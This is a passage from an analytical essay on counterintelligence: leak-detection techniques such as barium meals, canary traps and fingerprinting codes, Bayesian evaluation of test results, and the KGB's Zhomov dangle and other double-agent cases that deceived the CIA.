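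The planted item has to make A do something that B can see, because B learns nothing if A just files it away. Begoum described double agents as one way to plant such material, but the service then had to observe the reaction through a different operation. The item should also do B little harm when disclosed and be hard for A to learn in any other way.

B's officer must tell only the suspect and record when he did so. If he also mentions the locker on an office telephone, B can't tell whether A learned of it through a second channel or a tapped line. B should decide beforehand how long to watch and what will count as a reaction, or it may mistake an ordinary traveller near the lockers for a spy. B can also choose a similar locker at another station, mention it to nobody, and watch it too. If A's people linger at both, they are probably watching stations in general.

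Suppose B thinks there is a 50% chance that the officer has a second channel (the figures here are invented). If he has one, there is a 40% chance that A's team will appear and B will notice it. If he hasn't, there is a 2% chance that a team will appear for some other reason. Seeing the team then raises B's estimate to about 95%. But if a tapped telephone or a careless courier raises the 2% chance to 20%, seeing the team raises B's estimate only to about 67%.

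A may also recognise the test and leave the locker alone. If A has a mole in B who knows about the test, it can send a team to the locker so that B distrusts an honest source.

### The water shortage at Midway

American naval codebreakers used a planted message in May 1942 to find out what a code name meant. They knew from partly decoded signals that Japan was preparing to attack a place it called AF. Commander Joseph Rochefort's unit at Pearl Harbor believed AF was Midway, an American-held atoll in the Pacific, but some officers in Washington doubted it.

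Jasper Holmes, who worked with Rochefort, suggested that Midway report a breakdown in its fresh-water plant. The Americans sent the instructions by undersea cable, which the Japanese could not intercept, and Midway then radioed the false report in plain English. Soon afterwards, the codebreakers read a Japanese message reporting that AF was short of water.

The Americans expected the Japanese to hear the report and wanted to see what name they would give the place that sent it. If AF had been somewhere else, a Japanese report of a water shortage there in the same few days would have been an unlikely coincidence. The Americans inferred that an attack was coming from the rest of the traffic, not from this test. The test also depended on the Japanese not knowing that the Americans could read their code, because an officer who knew could have deliberately used the wrong name.

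### Vardy v Rooney

Coleen Rooney, the wife of the footballer Wayne Rooney, suspected that someone was leaking posts from her private Instagram account to the *Sun* newspaper. In 2019 she posted invented stories and hid them from every follower except the account of Rebekah Vardy, another footballer's wife. She kept screenshots showing who had viewed them. The *Sun* ran stories about a flooded basement and a trip to Mexico to look into choosing a baby's sex. Rooney then publicly named Vardy's account as the source, and Vardy sued her for libel.

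The planted posts were strong evidence that the stories had leaked through Vardy's account, but other people could have used the account. In *Vardy v Rooney* (2022), Mrs Justice Steyn of the High Court therefore weighed the posts with other evidence, including messages between Vardy and her agent, Caroline Watt. In one, Watt told Vardy that she herself was behind an earlier leak. The judge found that Watt had probably passed the information to the *Sun*, and that Vardy had known about this, condoned it and actively taken part. She dismissed Vardy's claim because Rooney's accusation was substantially true.

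Many of the messages were missing. Watt said her telephone had fallen into the North Sea, but the judge thought it unlikely that she had lost it by accident.

### A different copy for each suspect

In a canary trap, a term from Tom Clancy's novel *Patriot Games* (1987), each suspect receives a slightly different version of the same document. Suppose the sender chooses six places in a memo and writes two wordings for each, such as "begin" and "start". The wordings can be combined in 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, or 64, ways, so that many people can each receive a distinct copy.

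If a newspaper prints the whole memo, the sender can tell whose copy it had. If it quotes a passage containing only two of the six places where the wording varies, 16 people could have been the source. Clancy's hero put the changes in lurid summary paragraphs so that a reporter would want to quote them word for word.

Two recipients who compare their copies can find every place where the copies differ, about three of the six on average, and mix the two versions before leaking the memo. They can't see the marked places where their copies agree, so those still narrow the search, typically to about eight people. But if the sender has used all 64 combinations, the mixed version will match the copy of someone who had nothing to do with the leak.

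The sender can prevent this by using fewer combinations, such as eight versions chosen so that any two differ in at least three places. A mixture of two versions then matches nobody's copy, so the sender knows that people have compared notes.

A leaker can defeat all of these schemes by paraphrasing the memo, which removes the changes even if he hasn't found them. But the sender can also vary facts. In 2023 Apple reportedly traced a leak by giving employees different combinations of software release dates. A date is more likely than a choice of verb to survive paraphrase, though a cautious leaker can say "in the spring". False dates may also mislead employees who need the right ones.

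Ordinary office habits can also ruin a trap. In 2008 Elon Musk reportedly sent Tesla's employees individually altered emails to catch a leaker, but the company's general counsel forwarded his own copy to the staff, so anyone could leak that version without being identified.

The method works well when an organisation hands out large files under controlled conditions. Elections Alberta's *Unauthorized Use of List of Electors* (2026) explains that the agency, which runs elections in the Canadian province, adds security features to each copy of the voter list. When a group called the Centurion Project gave people access to the list, the agency used these features to trace it to the copy it had supplied to the Republican Party of Alberta. Because the features did not show who had passed the copy on, a judge ordered the party and the group to name, within four days, everyone to whom they had given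 the list or access to it.

### Codes that survive comparison

In *Collusion-Secure Fingerprinting for Digital Data* (1998), Dan Boneh and James Shaw showed how to catch recipients who compare their copies. They assumed that these recipients can alter a mark only where their copies differ.

Ann, Ben and Carl each receive a report with 20 marked places, each worded in one of two ways, 0 or 1. The sender secretly labels ten of the places red and the other ten blue.

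| Recipient | Wording in the red places | Wording in the blue places |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 1 |
| Ben | 0 | 1 |
| Carl | 0 | 0 |

Only Ann's copy has a 1 in any red place. Ben's and Carl's copies agree in those places, so the two can't find the red marks even if they collude. A leaked copy with a red 1 therefore implicates Ann. In the same way, a leaked copy with a blue 0 implicates Carl. If every red place has a 0 and every blue place has a 1, the sender accuses Ben.

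Ann and Carl could frame Ben only by producing exactly that pattern. Their copies differ in all 20 places, so comparing them would not show which places are red and which are blue. Ann and Carl would have to guess which ten are red, with one chance in 184,756 of being right.

Boneh and Shaw proved that some risk of error always remains when there are at least three recipients and two of them may collude. The sender can make the risk as small as he likes by adding marks. But the length of the code they designed for large numbers of recipients grows roughly with the fourth power of the number of colluders, so guarding against twice as many colluders requires about 16 times as many marks.

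In *Optimal Probabilistic Fingerprint Codes* (2003), the mathematician Gábor Tardos presented a much shorter code. The sender secretly picks a probability for each place where the wording varies, and gives each recipient wording 1 with that probability. When a copy leaks, the sender looks at the places where it has wording 1. A recipient who had the same wording gains points, more if it was rare, and one who had wording 0 loses points. An innocent person's gains and losses tend to cancel, while the colluders' combined score keeps rising until at least one of them stands out.

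Tardos's original formula requires 100 marks, multiplied by the square of the number of colluders and by the natural logarithm of the number of recipients divided by the acceptable risk of accusing anyone innocent, rounded up. With a 1% risk, it gives these lengths:

| Colluders the code must withstand | Marks needed for 64 recipients | Marks needed for 1,000,000 recipients |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,600 | 7,600 |
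| 5 | 22,500 | 47,500 |
| 10 | 90,000 | 190,000 |

A code needs only a few more marks to cover extra recipients, but many more to withstand extra colluders. Later researchers reduced the constant of 100, though Tardos proved that no code could improve on this general pattern. A film or a large database has room for thousands of marks, but a two-page memo does not, so someone who wants to trace a leaked memo has to keep the list of recipients short and hope that they don't compare copies. The codes also don't work against paraphrase, because a person who rewrites everything removes the marks without having to find them.

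### What silence means

If a marked item never reappears, the suspect may be honest, but he may instead have kept the item to himself, or the adversary may have received it and done nothing visible. The item's absence should therefore reassure a service more when a real leak would usually have shown up.

Suppose a service thinks there is a 50% chance that a suspect is leaking. If he is, he passes on each marked item 40% of the time, and the service always notices. Three tests would all detect nothing with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 0.22, if he were leaking, and with probability 1 if he were not. After three such results, the chance that he is leaking is 0.22 divided by 1.22, or about 18%. If the service noticed only half the items he passed on, the same results would lower its estimate only to about 34%.

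More tests help only if the suspect doesn't know about them. A mole in the office that designs the tests may pass on nothing marked, however many tests the service runs. The last column of the table assumes that half of all leakers would have such a warning:

| Silent tests | Chance that he is leaking if no leaker has a warning | Chance that he is leaking if half of leakers have one |
|---|---|---|
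| 1 | 38% | 44% |
| 3 | 18% | 38% |
| 6 | 4% | 34% |
| 9 | 1% | 34% |

Passing nine tests nearly clears the source if nobody could have warned him about them. If someone could have, the estimated chance that he is disloyal can't fall below one in three, however many tests he passes. The service would do better to find out who knew about the tests than to run a tenth.

### The CIA tests its communications

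The CIA faced this problem after it began losing its Soviet agents in 1985. According to an abstract of the CIA Inspector General's report, the agency considered three explanations: the agents or their handlers had made mistakes, the KGB had got into the Moscow station or the agency's communications, or there was a mole.

In late 1985 and 1986, officers ran tests to see whether the KGB was reading messages between headquarters and stations abroad. Such a test might use a cable that falsely named a KGB officer as a new CIA agent. If Moscow suddenly recalled him, somebody had probably read the cable. Orleans writes in the CIA's journal that the operations "returned only negatives".

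As far as anyone knows, the negative results correctly indicated that the communications were secure. The leak was Aldrich Ames, who had carried bundles of documents out of headquarters in plastic bags. By October 1985 he was in full-time language training, so he may never have seen the planted messages. Even if the KGB had obtained one, it might not have reacted, to avoid drawing more attention to its source. Ames's handlers had told him they regretted that the rapid arrests of the agents he betrayed had put him in danger.

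The officers could conclude only that an intrusion into their communications was less likely than before. If they had thought all three explanations equally likely, and had expected an intrusion to produce a visible reaction 60% of the time, silence should have lowered the chance of an intrusion from 33% to about 17% and raised the other two to about 42% each. The result did not help them decide between careless handling and a mole, because neither would necessarily have produced a reaction to a planted cable.

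The evidence that drew the CIA's attention to Ames came from outside its operations. In August 1992 investigators matched his bank deposits with his 1985 meetings with a Soviet diplomat. The CIA and FBI had authorised the meetings, and the bank had recorded the deposits for its own purposes. Ames had let colleagues believe that his wife's family was rich. That might have explained his money, but not why he deposited it after lunch with the diplomat. The match did not prove espionage, and the CIA Inspector General reports that investigators became certain only in September 1993, when a search of his household rubbish produced a copy of a note to the Russians.

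### Reading the adversary's own messages

British intelligence had a far better check on its double agents during the Second World War. By the end of 1941 its codebreakers could read the hand ciphers and Enigma machine traffic of the Abwehr, the German military intelligence service. When GARBO sent a report to the Abwehr station in Madrid, the station forwarded it to Berlin by radio. The British had written the report, so they could recognise it in the decrypted traffic and see what Madrid had added or left out. They could also read Berlin's comments and next questions.

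Every report from a double agent was in effect a barium meal, and the British monitored the results continuously. The decrypts were good evidence because the Germans wrote the messages for one another and didn't know that the British could read them. German officers who doubted GARBO had no reason to hide their doubts from their own headquarters in order to mislead the British.

The decrypts had also helped the British to judge Juan Pujol before they gave him the name GARBO. Early in 1942 they were reading German messages about a spy who claimed to be in Britain but made strange mistakes about the country. Pujol was in Lisbon, inventing his reports, and had been trying to volunteer to the British. His story matched the decrypts, which he did not know the British had, and this showed that he had written the reports. It was also evidence that he was not a dangle, since the German station in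 Madrid was presenting his inventions to Berlin as real intelligence.

This check had limits. German offices often communicated by landline, which the British could not intercept, so finding no comment in the intercepts did not show that Berlin had ignored a report. The careers of Abwehr officers in Madrid also depended on their star agent, so their praise for him was weaker evidence than a decision by the German army would have been.

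Japanese messages partly filled the gap. In late May 1944 Hitler told the Japanese ambassador, Hiroshi Oshima, that he expected landings in several places, followed by the main attack across the Strait of Dover. Oshima reported this to Tokyo in a cipher that the Americans could read, so the Allies learned what Hitler believed without relying on the Abwehr. They still did not know why he believed it. He might have thought the same even if no double agent had mentioned Dover, because it was the shortest crossing.

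### Two sources with one controller

A second report is the strongest evidence when its source would have been unlikely to confirm a false story. Suppose a source tells service B about a new missile, and a well-placed second source confirms it. The second source would confirm a true story 80% of the time but, having no connection to the first, would confirm a false one only 10% of the time. The confirmation is then eight times as likely if the story is true.

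Now suppose that, if the story is false, there is a 20% chance that one controller directs both sources and will have the second repeat it. The probability of a false confirmation rises from 10% to 28%, and a confirmation is less than three times as likely if the story is true as if it is false. If one controller certainly directs both sources, the second report adds no support for the story.

Two honest sources can also repeat the same mistake if both heard it from the same colleague. An analyst therefore has to trace each report back to whoever first saw or recorded the fact, and then ask three things about that person:

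- Could the source or his controller have influenced what the person saw or wrote?
- Did the controller know that the judge might consult this evidence?
- Would the evidence look different if the source were under hostile control?

Bank records and the accountant's ration list that caught Guber do well on these questions because somebody made them for an unrelated purpose before the investigation began. A document that arrives just after the judge expresses a doubt does badly. Even good evidence can lose its independence. If the Germans had discovered that the British were reading Abwehr traffic, they could have filled it with false praise for an agent they no longer trusted.

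According to Orleans's article in the CIA's journal, the KGB officer who volunteered to the CIA in 1987 predicted that the KGB would send false volunteers to the Moscow station, and people matching his descriptions appeared over the next few months. Their arrival seemed to confirm his information, but the confirmation was not independent because the KGB had sent both him and the volunteers.

The *Englandspiel*, a German operation against the Dutch resistance, shows how one controller can make several sources appear to confirm each other. In March 1942 the Germans captured Huub Lauwers, a radio operator for the Special Operations Executive, the British organisation that supported resistance in occupied Europe. He transmitted under German control but left out the security check meant to show he was free. London overlooked the omission and sent more agents. The Germans captured them as they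 landed and took over their radios too. London took each new transmitter as a sign that the network was healthy, and the Germans captured more than fifty agents in all.

In August 1943 two of the prisoners, Pieter Dourlein and Ben Ubbink, escaped and eventually reached neutral Switzerland. They could tell London that the Germans controlled its agents' radios, which no message sent over those radios would reveal. But the Germans used a captured radio to warn London that the two men were now working for the Gestapo, and when they reached England the British locked them up.

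## How controlled agents passed CIA vetting in the 1980s

Unlike London in 1943, which still believed in a Dutch network that the Germans had destroyed, the CIA knew by 1987 that it had lost most of its agents in the Soviet Union. It did not know why, and the KGB sent an officer, Aleksandr Zhomov, who offered to explain. He correctly predicted a wave of false volunteers, and the CIA dealt with him for three years under the code name GTPROLOGUE. Orleans pieced the case together from memoirs, histories and interviews, because the files apparently remain secret.

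### What Ames sold

Aldrich Ames, a counterintelligence officer in the CIA's Soviet division, began spying for the KGB in the spring of 1985 by giving it the names of dangles the CIA had already recognised. Once the KGB knew which of its dangles had failed, it could work out what had given them away. Ames later coached his handlers on how to improve their dangles, and at least a few of the ones that followed may have fooled the CIA as a result.

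On 13 June 1985, Aldrich Ames sold the KGB the names of more than a dozen genuine agents, including Soviet military and intelligence officers, for $2 million. CIA director John Deutch later cited ten agents betrayed that year and at least nine deaths, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Chief Gives New Details on Damage Done by Ames* (1995).

The KGB arrested the agents over the next 18 months. So many arrests so quickly suggested a traitor in the CIA. To divert suspicion, the KGB offered the Americans two other explanations, starting in 1986 at the latest.

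One explanation was that the KGB had broken into the Moscow station's equipment or communications. Between March and October 1986, a CIA officer in Bonn received six letters from "Mister X", who claimed to be a KGB officer and blamed a recent loss on such a break-in. The CIA later decided that Mister X did not exist. Clayton Lonetree, a Marine guard at the Moscow embassy whom the KGB had entrapped through a love affair, might have let its technicians in. But he turned himself in, and after his court martial in August 1987 the CIA questioned him at length and concluded that he had not let them in. The communications tests of 1986 had found nothing either, so this explanation already seemed less likely when Zhomov appeared.

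According to the other explanation, the KGB's Second Chief Directorate, which handled counterintelligence inside the Soviet Union, had caught the agents through brilliant surveillance, helped by American carelessness. CIA officers in Moscow were inclined to believe this because they had begun to fear that the KGB could follow them in ways they could neither detect nor escape. Orleans could not establish whether Ames had told the KGB about that fear.

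### The man on the Red Arrow

In December 1986 Valentin Klimenko, who ran the directorate's work against Americans in Moscow, reportedly gave Zhomov a month to plan "something special" for the CIA. Zhomov was 32, had served in the KGB for ten years and spoke almost perfect English. He supervised the teams that followed CIA officers around the city.

Jack Downing, the CIA's station chief, regularly took the Red Arrow, the night train to Leningrad. One night in May 1987, Zhomov approached him in the last carriage and handed him papers that included recent surveillance photographs of Downing and his wife, and a long note. Zhomov described his job accurately but left out his name. He wrote that he was tired of the Soviet system, his marriage was failing and he wanted to move to America. He offered to spy in return for the CIA's help, and dictated how they would communicate.

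In June he warned that the KGB was about to send the station a series of false volunteers, chosen to appeal to the Americans, so that the station's officers would have no time for real ones. In another delivery that month he supplied a complete and accurate list of the agents the KGB had arrested in 1985 and 1986 and what had happened to each. He attributed every loss to Soviet surveillance and poor American methods. He added the KGB's assessments of Downing and his predecessor.

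The list was excellent feed material because the CIA could check the names against the agents it knew had disappeared, and the KGB gave up very little by confirming them. An accurate list showed that Zhomov had access to the files, but he would have had that access whether he was genuine or controlled. The CIA had no comparable way to check the cause he gave for the disappearances, which was the only part the KGB needed it to believe.

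The volunteers began to arrive in July, and more followed over the next four months. Orleans writes that they established Zhomov's credibility before he passed on the false explanation, but also dates the list to June, before the first volunteer appeared. The CIA therefore had the explanation before it saw any prediction come true, and could have judged the two separately.

Zhomov had warned the CIA that the KGB wanted to keep the station busy with false volunteers. If the station turned them all away, the KGB might wonder who had exposed them, so the Soviet division protected Zhomov by telling the station to treat them as genuine. They soon took up most of its officers' time, although everyone involved knew they would produce nothing reliable.

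### The rule about staff officers

Zhomov benefited from the CIA's informal rule that the KGB never dangled its own staff officers. The rule rested on Burton Gerber's 1971 review, which had found no such case, and FBI agents had separately come to the same view. Many officers in the division treated Gerber's finding as a guarantee about the future, though he does not seem to have meant it as one.

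The evidence for the rule was weak. Gerber had judged most of the volunteers in his sample genuine, so the sample contained few dangles of any kind. If one KGB dangle in ten were a staff officer, a random sample of 20 dangles would still include no staff officers about 12% of the time. The KGB could also change its practice once it learned that the CIA relied on it.

Orleans infers that Ames probably told the KGB about the rule, since he had held several posts in the division and was advising his handlers on dangles. But the KGB had another reason to choose a staff officer, because a driver or a clerk could not plausibly have known how it caught every agent on the list. Klimenko's choice therefore doesn't prove that the KGB knew about the rule.

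The argument at headquarters continued despite the rule. Gerber, who now ran the Soviet division, and his deputy, Paul Redmond, were suspicious from the start. Some colleagues found it unsettling that a volunteer had appeared at just this moment, in just this job, with an answer to the question that worried them most. Gerber and Redmond still decided to continue. Zhomov would be a valuable source if he was genuine, and if he was a dangle, his reports would show where the KGB wanted to mislead the CIA.

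That reasoning was sound, but its second half is useful only to a service that eventually decides whether an agent is controlled. If the CIA had concluded early that the KGB controlled Zhomov, his insistence that surveillance was the cause would have been evidence that it was not, and would have shown that the KGB was willing to risk a staff officer to hide the real cause. While the division remained undecided, it could neither accept his explanation nor learn anything from its being false.

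### How the contact plan prevented questions

Under Zhomov's plan, Downing was to drive every Friday evening to one of several restaurants or cinemas, leave his car unlocked and go inside. Zhomov would search the briefcase in the car, supposedly to read the diplomatic mail, and put new documents in it. Downing was to leave any message for Zhomov there in a marked envelope. The two could also exchange things on the Red Arrow.

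Downing kept almost every Friday free and cut his train journeys to one every three months. Zhomov came about once a month, on a Friday that nobody could predict. The CIA apparently never reached him any other way.

Zhomov had a good excuse for refusing anything more. Meetings with sources in Moscow had to be very short, and officers of his directorate had no reason to travel abroad. If Downing had asked for a longer talk in the city, Zhomov could have answered that his own surveillance teams would notice his absence. This excuse also supported his false account of the arrests, and the better the KGB's surveillance seemed, the more reasonable it was for him to avoid questions about it.

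As a result, the CIA could use hardly any of the six traditional validation methods. Even surveillance was impractical, because Zhomov directed the KGB's surveillance teams. If the CIA sent him written questions, he and his colleagues had weeks to compose the replies.

A case officer normally has some power over an agent, who depends on him for money, safety or encouragement. Zhomov reversed this relationship. Downing waited for him, and the CIA could only threaten to expose him or stop cooperating, neither of which would have helped the agency.

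### The warning signs

The division's counterintelligence officers saw most of the signs at the time. Orleans lists them in hindsight and notes that genuine sources can show the same signs.

| What the CIA could see | How a genuine officer might have explained it |
|---|---|
| He claimed only occasional access to subjects that someone in his job should have known well | The KGB kept its files in separate compartments |
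| He answered test questions vaguely or improbably | He was frightened, or had to write in a hurry |
| He decided when and how every contact took place | He knew the surveillance better than any American |
| He arrived with an answer to the CIA's most urgent question | The arrests were the biggest event in his department |
| He said he was saving his best material until he reached the West | It was his only insurance that the CIA would get him out |
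| He never asked when he would be leaving | None that fits the rest of his story |
| The KGB handled two of the false volunteers so badly that it gave them away | Even a good service makes mistakes |

Most of these explanations are reasonable, and a genuine agent might well have needed several of them. But the sixth sign conflicts with what Zhomov said about himself. A man who wants to escape a failing marriage and a system he hates, and who is saving his secrets until he gets out, should want to know when he will leave.

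CIA officers should also have given the last sign more weight. According to Zhomov, the directorate had caught the CIA's agents through its own skill, without inside help. Yet the Moscow station seems to have blamed the exposure of the two false volunteers on the directorate's habitual incompetence. Officers could not consistently hold both views, though either might have been correct.

After the summer of 1987 Zhomov never again supplied anything that was sure to hurt the KGB. Counterintelligence officers pushed to ask him harder questions, but some of the division's leaders resisted, fearing that this would "make him mad". Officers also badly wanted a success after the losses, a desire one former CIA executive recognised from other cases, and Orleans thinks it may have led them to scrutinise Zhomov less closely.

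### A defector's photograph and a missed ferry

In November 1989 Sergey Papushin, a former officer of the Second Chief Directorate, defected to the FBI in New Jersey. The CIA showed him a photograph of its source GTPROLOGUE, whose name it did not know, and he recognised Zhomov, whom he had known at work. Papushin also gave the CIA its first independent account of Zhomov's private life, saying that Zhomov was happily married and doted on his daughter.

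Papushin did not seem to know that Zhomov was dealing with the Americans, so he had no obvious reason to support or undermine the story. But colleagues often know little about each other's marriages, and Papushin's account did not rule out that Zhomov was hiding troubles at home. The account weakened Zhomov's stated motive but did not show who was directing him.

By April 1990 the five people at headquarters who knew about the case were voting informally after each exchange with him. In only about half of the votes did a majority judge him genuine. The division then tested him by offering to smuggle him out of the country, a test he could not pass with a vague letter. Richard Stolz, the head of the CIA's operations directorate, gave final approval on 5 April, on the recommendation of Milt Bearden, who had succeeded Gerber.

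Zhomov had already agreed and supplied passport photographs. CIA technicians altered an American passport for him, and officers left it at a hiding place in Moscow. He was to travel to Estonia on 10 July and take the ferry to Helsinki.

The test was a good one because the two possible results were so unequal for a dangle. Suppose officers thought there was a 50% chance that he was genuine, that a genuine officer would reach the ferry 70% of the time, and that the KGB would let a dangle board it 1% of the time. If he had arrived in Helsinki, the chance that he was genuine would have risen to nearly 99%. If he had not, it would have fallen only to about 23%, because a real defector might lose his nerve or see policemen on the quay. (The figures are invented.)

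Zhomov had not arrived by 14 July. Mike Cline, Downing's successor, took the Red Arrow with his wife in case Zhomov tried to explain himself. A man who may have been Zhomov slipped her a furious note saying that the false identity was too dangerous to use and that he would have to lie low. In Leningrad the Clines were under unusually heavy surveillance, and Zhomov was plainly visible among the people following them. An officer who had just abandoned an attempt to flee would have been unlikely to show himself so openly, even if his job required him to be there, and the division concluded that the KGB had controlled him from the beginning.

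His later career supports that conclusion. He stayed in Russian counterintelligence, served for a time as its liaison with the CIA, helped arrange the 2010 spy exchange in Vienna and rose to colonel-general. His superiors would hardly have promoted a man who had secretly given the Americans a list of their executed agents.

### What the KGB gained

The KGB learned how CIA officers in Moscow communicated with a source, what they wanted to know and how two station chiefs behaved. It saw the CIA's plan for getting someone out through Estonia and kept the passport. It also wasted much of the station's time and almost certainly took the CIA's money. Some writers put the payment at more than $1 million, but Orleans considers that figure unproven.

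Zhomov's reports also harmed at least one genuine source. In 1989 the CIA appears to have relied on them when it dismissed information from Sergey Fedorenko, a former Soviet academic, as possibly controlled by the KGB. Ames was one of the few people in the agency who correctly argued that Zhomov's information did not apply to Fedorenko.

Ames did not know that the KGB controlled Zhomov. During 1990 he warned the KGB that the CIA had a source in the Second Chief Directorate, and his handler assured him that the source would not betray him. The KGB could check whether Ames was still reporting honestly by comparing his warnings with its own records of the operation.

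It is much harder to say whether Zhomov protected Ames. CIA officers seem to have treated the surveillance story as at most one possible explanation worth checking, and none seems to have preferred it to the idea of a mole. Ames became one of several suspects in November 1989, but investigators did not concentrate on him until the spring of 1991. They might have reached him sooner if Zhomov had never appeared, or they might have been just as slow, since the division had few investigators and many other demands on them. If the KGB only wanted to gain time, it may have succeeded without anybody believing the story.

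Basic facts are also uncertain. Sandra Grimes and Jeanne Vertefeuille, two CIA officers who hunted for the mole, dated Zhomov's first approach to June 1988. Orleans, who followed most published accounts, dated it a year earlier. Klimenko's version, in his 2018 autobiography, contradicts the other accounts on important points, and he had a reputation to protect. No court established the facts about Ames, because he and his wife pleaded guilty in April 1994. The Senate Intelligence Committee complained in its report that year that the agreed statement of facts did not explain how he had escaped detection for so long.

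### Cuba and East Germany

Cuban intelligence also deceived the CIA in this way. In June 1987, a month after Zhomov boarded the Red Arrow, a Cuban intelligence officer named Florentino Aspillaga defected in Vienna. He told the CIA that nearly every spy it had recruited in Cuba since the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961 was a double agent working for Fidel Castro.

In July 1987 Cuban television began a six-part series on American spying. The Los Angeles Times' *Duped CIA, 'Double Agents' Claim* describes hidden-camera film of people picking up bags, marking benches and leaving electronic equipment. Cuban double agents then described how they had fooled the CIA, some for as long as 20 years. Time reported that year that Cuba probably aired the material because Aspillaga was already talking. The agents' cover was gone, and Castro could turn an intelligence loss into a propaganda success without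 further loss.

Published counts of the Cuban doubles differ because people counted different things:

- The Los Angeles Times (1990) wrote of "more than two dozen CIA agents" unmasked in Havana in 1987. Its source was a man named Rodriguez, who said he had worked for Cuban counterintelligence for over 20 years and drawn a CIA salary for about seven of them. The phrase probably refers to doubles like him, though it could also cover the Americans they exposed.
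- Reuters' *Fidel Castro, spy master, bedeviled U.S* (2012) gives a total of four dozen over almost three decades, from a book by a veteran CIA analyst. Spyscape's *How Cuban Spies Became World Class Intelligence Traffickers* identifies the analyst as Brian Latell, who had interviewed Aspillaga at length.
- Aspillaga's "nearly every" is a proportion, and without knowing how many Cubans the CIA recruited, nobody can turn it into a number.

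Latell's count and Aspillaga's claim may not be independent, since Latell could have got much of his information from Aspillaga. As a new defector, Aspillaga also had a reason to make his news sound important, and Castro's government had a reason to boast. But Aspillaga and the government were on opposite sides by then, and the film of American officials at work would have been hard to fake. The scale of the deception is fairly well established, even if the exact number of controlled agents is not.

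There is less public evidence about East Germany. Markus Wolf, who ran its foreign intelligence service for more than 30 years, claimed in his memoirs that by the late 1980s every CIA agent in the country had either been a double agent from the start or become one. Wolf was defending his life's work, but Benjamin Fischer, formerly the CIA's chief historian, also accepts that the failure there was very large. History News Network's *CIA Fooled by Massive Cold War Double-Agent Failure* reports that Fischer counts nearly 100 false recruits in East Germany, Cuba and the Soviet Union, and later Russia. If four dozen were Cuban, about 50 were from the other two countries, but Fischer and Latell may not have used the same definition.

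Fischer blames careerism and the CIA's dependence on volunteers. According to the Washington Free Beacon, he thinks the agency rarely managed to recruit people it had chosen itself. But the stake-outs that Begoum described in 1962 would also have fooled a service that chose its own recruits. Cuba and East Germany were small countries with strong security police, so the police could easily be the first to find any citizen whom the CIA could easily meet.

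### What the polygraphs showed

The CIA relied heavily on the polygraph, but it never required Zhomov to take one. Some of the Cuban doubles later claimed to have passed the test, and Ames passed it in 1986 and 1991 while he was spying for Moscow.

These cases do not show how often the test misses double agents. A Cuban double who failed it would probably have lost the CIA's confidence years before 1987, and Havana would have had no success to show on television. Calculating the miss rate requires knowing how many doubles failed the test as well as how many passed.

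Passing a polygraph is also weaker evidence that an agent is genuine where doubles are common. Suppose that 90% of genuine agents pass and 30% of doubles do. If the CIA tests 100 recruits in a country where only 10 are doubles, 81 genuine agents and 3 doubles pass, so fewer than 4% of those who pass are doubles. If 90 of the 100 are doubles, 9 genuine agents and 27 doubles pass, so three-quarters of those who pass are doubles. The CIA could have allowed for this only if it had known how many of its Cuban recruits were doubles, and it was using the test to find that out.

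### Reports that reached the White House without a warning

A service can limit the damage from a suspect source by telling readers of its reports about the suspicion. CIA rules allowed officers to circulate information from a double agent if the report clearly described the source as doubtful. In October 1995, after an 18-month investigation of the damage done by Ames, Deutch announced that officers had broken this rule. In *Statement to the Public on the Ames Damage Assessment*, Deutch (1995) called it "most troubling of all" that readers had not known when some of the most sensitive reports came from sources that the CIA knew or suspected were under KGB control.

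In December, Deutch said that officers had failed to disclose in 35 reports that the information came from Soviet double agents. Another 60 reports came from agents whom the CIA only suspected of being doubles. Three of these 95 reports had gone to the president. Senator Arlen Specter, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, had said a month earlier that 11 of the 35 had reached presidents. Specter and his deputy, Bob Kerrey, also objected that the CIA had not fully reviewed every report from the doubles and that the State Department had taken no part in the survey of readers, which would make 95 a minimum.

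Several people knew about the doubts. One intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times (1995) that the former reports chief of the Soviet division, whom investigators had singled out, "wasn't the sole owner of that assessment". Officials may have left out the warnings because they believed they could separate the true material from the false. *Of Knowing and Not Knowing*, an opinion article in the same newspaper, gave a less generous explanation, which could also be true: the CIA did not want the president to learn that its best agents had disappeared and that it couldn't say why. A report marked "from a double agent" would have raised the question of what had happened to them.

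The CIA's defenders replied that the doubles had supplied some good intelligence. They probably had, since double agents need to pass some genuine information to be believed. But a reader who doesn't know that an adversary chose the facts can draw a false conclusion from true ones. If Moscow passed authentic plans for three new missiles but concealed that it had cancelled six others, an American analyst could confirm every page and still overestimate the Soviet programme.

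Deutch believed that Moscow had wanted to influence American weapons research and purchases. According to Government Executive's *Rethinking Intelligence* (1996), he told Congress that the reports had played "a substantial role" in shaping the debate and had led the CIA and the Pentagon to overestimate Russian military strength. Specter suggested that the Pentagon might have wasted billions of dollars as a result, but the evidence for that is weaker. Deutch's investigators found that the effect on individual programmes ranged from negligible to measurable "only on the margin", and a Pentagon review found no purchase that the tainted reports alone had decided. The investigators also found no major case in which Moscow had manoeuvred American or NATO arms negotiators into giving up a weapon. The reports could have strengthened a general belief in Soviet power without deciding any single purchase,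 and the cost of that effect is hard to estimate.

The CIA's Inspector General recommended holding 12 officers responsible, 11 of whom had already retired. Deutch reprimanded the one still at the agency and reprimanded or warned four others. He said he would have dismissed two more if they had still worked there, and he took no action against the remaining five.

### The Agent Validation System

The CIA began changing its procedures before it understood any of this. In 1987, after earlier trouble with double agents, it started work on the Agent Validation System, a formal counterintelligence review meant to test every source for hostile control. It introduced the system to its operations directorate in 1991.

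Orleans argues that such reviews must continue throughout a source's career, and that no single measure should exempt him from scrutiny, least of all the value of his information. In the summer of 1987, Zhomov would have scored well for the value of his information but badly on almost every other measure.

The new system did not stop the misleading reports, which continued until 1994. Even when a review finds a source doubtful, someone still has to tell the people who read his reports. Another problem was that Ames gave Moscow details of how the CIA validated its agents. He stayed at the agency for almost three years after the system began, so the CIA had to assume that the Russians knew at least part of what its reviewers would look for.

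In 1995 Deutch promised to revitalise validation by involving analysts and counterintelligence officers from the start of each case. He also assigned the National Intelligence Council, which was outside the operations directorate, to run a new review of sensitive reports on behalf of their readers. He changed the promotion standards to reward officers more for the quality of the agents they recruited than for the number.

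## Accepting losses to protect a valuable source

In 1987 the CIA's Moscow officers spent most of their time on volunteers the agency knew were false, because turning them away might have exposed Zhomov. He was false too, but services face the same choice with genuine sources. When a source reports something that few people on the other side know, the service running him can act on it and risk exposing him, hold back and accept the loss, or act under a cover story that gives the adversary another explanation.

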